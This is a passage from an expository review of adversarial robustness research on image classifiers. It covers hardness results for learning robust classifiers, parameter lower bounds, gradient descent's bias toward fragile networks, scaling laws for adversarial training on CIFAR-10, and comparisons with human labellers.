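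But at d = 3,072 the learner would have to test about 10⁹²⁵ candidates. To show that there isn't always a shortcut, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task whose robust solution is hard to find. They start with a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution and choose a random lower-dimensional subspace. Inside it, they replace the Gaussian with two well-separated distributions, one for each class, whose low-order statistics match those of a Gaussian. A classifier that uses the right subspace is robust, but a learner that doesn't know the subspace can get almost no information about it from averages over the data.

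The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Most known training methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this description. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d to find a robust classifier, even if the answers are exponentially precise. When there is no attacker, however, an efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier that solves the same task. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) later built a task whose best classifier withstands perturbations about as large as the inputs. They proved that learning a robust classifier for this task is hard under a standard cryptographic assumption, without restricting the algorithm to statistical queries.

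These tasks show that computation can be an obstacle to robustness, but they don't establish that it is one for photographs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) distinguishes tasks with no efficient robust classifier from tasks where one exists but is hard to learn. If computation does limit image classifiers, the speed with which people recognise attacked photographs suggests that the difficulty lies in learning.

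Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, found obstacles to learning a robust classifier in much simpler problems, where inputs are n bits and errors are counted by the error-region definition. Suppose the first two bits of every natural input are equal. The true label might be the first bit or the second, and the learner cannot tell which from any number of natural examples. Flipping one of these two bits creates an input on which the two rules disagree, so any classifier's error under attack is at least one half for one of the rules. This problem arises with only two bits, so it does not depend on high dimension.

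Robust learning can also fail when the bits are independent and random. For example, a rule might label an input "yes" only if 30 particular bits are all 1. About one input in a billion satisfies it, so a learner will probably see only "no" examples and be unable to tell which bits matter. An attacker who knows the rule can typically reach a "yes" input with 15 flips, and a learner that always answers "no" will misclassify it. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, for inputs of n bits, a learner can handle such rules with a reasonable number of examples if the number of bits the attacker may flip is proportional to log n, but not if it grows any faster. By geometry alone, raising an error rate from 1% to one half takes about √n flips. So for large n, learning fails at much smaller perturbations than those at which geometry makes errors unavoidable.

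### Are the networks too small?

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show that if the classes are well separated, a ReLU network with roughly N × d parameters can correctly classify N training examples under attack, where d is the input dimension. They also show that robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when the classes are linearly separable.

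The proof uses a grid with K positions along each coordinate except the last, giving K^(d−1) points. Each point's last coordinate is just above or just below ½, which determines its class. A flat boundary at ½ on that coordinate classifies every point correctly, but an attacker can push any point across it. A robust classifier must therefore learn each point's class from its position in the grid. The classes can form any pattern, and most patterns are too complicated for a small network. For K = 4 and d = 3,072, the lower bound on the number of parameters is about 10³⁰⁸, up to a constant factor.

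Photographs are unlikely to be as irregular as an arbitrary pattern on a grid. For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of parameters that is exponential in k instead of d. But for CIFAR-10, with k = 20 and the smallest distance between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, this bound is less than one parameter, so it offers no evidence that CIFAR-10 networks are too small.

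In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied how many parameters a smooth function needs to fit n training examples with d input dimensions. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If the labels are partly random and a function with p parameters fits them with error below the noise level, then L is at least about √(nd/p). A smooth fit therefore requires about nd parameters, even though n parameters can be enough to fit the data.

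The proof relies on concentration of measure, which makes a smooth function nearly constant on almost all inputs from an isoperimetric distribution. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can therefore be close to +1 on many inputs or close to −1 on many inputs, but not both. The probability that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p adjustable parameters behaves like roughly e^p separate functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

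Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to real data in a passage they call highly speculative. For MNIST, assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predict that a robust network needs between one million and ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, assuming an effective dimension in the thousands, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than robust networks had at the time. With an effective dimension of 40, another estimate they cite, the same calculation gives about 560 million, which some of those networks already had.

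The law applies to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, so images need not be concentrated as a whole. But nobody has shown that images form such a mixture. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a limit by Wu and colleagues that needs no isoperimetry and grows only as n^(1/d). For 50,000 images with 3,072 values, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the limit hardly restricts smoothness. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the randomness in the labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that experiments had already shown that stopping early helps.

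### Gradient descent can choose the fragile solution

Gradient descent may find a fragile solution even when a robust one exists and the network and dataset are large enough. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on almost perpendicular points of length √d, where d is the input dimension. One robust solution gives each point its own hidden unit, which responds only near that point. If the points are exactly perpendicular, changing a label in this robust network takes a perturbation of at least about √d/4, or roughly 14 for d = 3,072.

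Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does not reach the robust solution. Once it has classified all the training points correctly, it moves towards networks that meet the first-order conditions for separating the classes with the smallest possible weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that all such networks are fragile. An attacker can move the input slightly away from every training point in its own class and towards every point in the other. The hidden units add up these small shifts, so a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes the label, where d is the input dimension and m is the number of training points. If m is proportional to d, this length stays constant as d grows, while the robust solution withstands perturbations proportional to √d.

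The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, changes the predicted label of every training point on every network that gradient flow could reach. Similar perturbations fool real networks on many images and transfer between networks. The proof covers only training points and requires fewer of them than dimensions, but in experiments the perturbation also changed nearly all predicted labels in much larger datasets.

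*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs from clustered data. On such data, gradient flow produces networks with high ordinary accuracy but poor robustness, however wide they are. Extra parameters may make a robust solution possible without leading gradient descent to it.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replied that a change to the hidden units can reverse this preference. Suppose each class consists of 50 small clusters, and the 100 cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Each input has one coordinate per centre, measuring how far it extends in that direction, so an input at a centre has a 1 for that centre and 0 for the others. A ReLU network tends to learn only the sum of the coordinates for each class. An attacker can lower all 50 coordinates of the correct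 class by 0.01 and raise the other 50 by 0.01. For an input at a centre, this changes the sums from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.1 therefore produces a tie, and a slightly longer one in the same direction produces an error.

A robust classifier has a separate unit for each cluster and raises each unit's output to a power, such as 3. After the same attack, the correct cluster contributes 0.99³ ≈ 0.97, while the 50 clusters of the other class together contribute 0.00005. This classifier withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres. With K clusters, the fragile classifier's limit is 1/√K, so it shrinks as the number of clusters grows. Neither limit depends on the number of pixel values.

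Min and Vidal proved these radii for the two classifiers, but they only conjecture that gradient flow finds the fragile one with ordinary ReLU units and the robust one with their modified units. They support the conjecture with a partial analysis and experiments. Shallow networks with the modified units were also much more robust on real datasets. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a related explanation, that networks trained to reduce ordinary error are fragile because they favour simple features over robust ones that are harder to fit.

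These results all concern ordinary training. Adversarial training optimizes for robustness directly, so a bias toward fragile solutions in ordinary training can't explain why adversarially trained networks still fail on many test images.

### How far have data and compute raised robust accuracy?

The 47% that Schmidt and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 was the best published result in 2018. By 2023, the leading network had a robust accuracy of 71.07% at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024, and the best network in Bunzel's 2026 survey reached 75.28%. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues' best network reached 57.3% at 4/255 in 2023. The early CIFAR-10 figure may be too high, because it predates AutoAttack, which was used to measure the later ones. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* also uses AutoAttack, but invites attacks tailored to individual defences where AutoAttack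 may overestimate robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much of this progress size and data can buy. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by generators that imitate CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Better artificial images also lowered the loss.

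The formula helped researchers use computation more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while an earlier network with 267 million parameters and the same training budget reached 70.69%. A network trained entirely on artificial images reached 71.7%. This progress therefore didn't require hundreds of millions of new photographs, which suggests that the original photographs contain more information about robust classification than earlier training had extracted.

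But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. The best network in the study used a little over 10²¹. The prediction therefore extrapolates across a factor of almost a billion in computation, from one family of networks and one training method. This makes it much better evidence that scaling this method requires a great deal of computation than that 90% is a ceiling.

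### How well do people do on the same images?

To investigate the predicted ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, then the originals. On average they gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images, and each did at least 21% worse on them than on the originals. If people also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 would score 85.31% by the same calculation.

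The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human participants agreed on the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the average human accuracy was 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error, and the other 19 come from images that still show the right object.

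Three participants from one research team are a very small sample, and other perturbations may fool people more often. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who fooled people with small ℓ2 perturbations of high-resolution photographs, and did so more easily when the perturbations came from a robust network. A classifier could also in principle exceed the human figure of 90% by returning the original label where a person no longer would.

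### The gains came at the same image dimension

Between 2018 and 2026, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 28 percentage points, with no change in the image dimension (3,072 pixel values) or the perturbation radius (8/255). The strong claim applies to every classifier, so at this radius it can explain errors on at most the roughly 25% of test images where the best network still fails. That limit would rise if stronger attacks revealed more errors.

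Under the conditional claim, robustness can improve when ordinary error falls, and the ordinary error of the most robust networks did fall, from about 13% to 6.4%. In the Gaussian formula of Prescott and colleagues, an attack adds a fixed amount to Φ⁻¹ of the error rate. With that amount fitted to the 2018 network, the formula predicts that this reduction would lower the error under attack from 53% to about 37%, but it fell to 24.7%. The comparison is rough because photographs aren't Gaussian, but it suggests that the networks also became more robust for a given error rate. Ordinary networks are further evidence of this, because they make fewer ordinary errors than the most robust networks and still fail on almost every image under attack.

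A shortage of data, a solution that is hard to compute, or a training method that nobody has yet improved could each explain the remaining failures equally well, since each would make progress slow and require increasing resources. The scaling study can estimate how much robustness would improve with more parameters or images under current methods, but not what a different method could achieve. A classifier with more than 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would refute the predicted ceiling, and neither the known distances between CIFAR-10 classes nor the estimates of intrinsic robustness rule out such a classifier.
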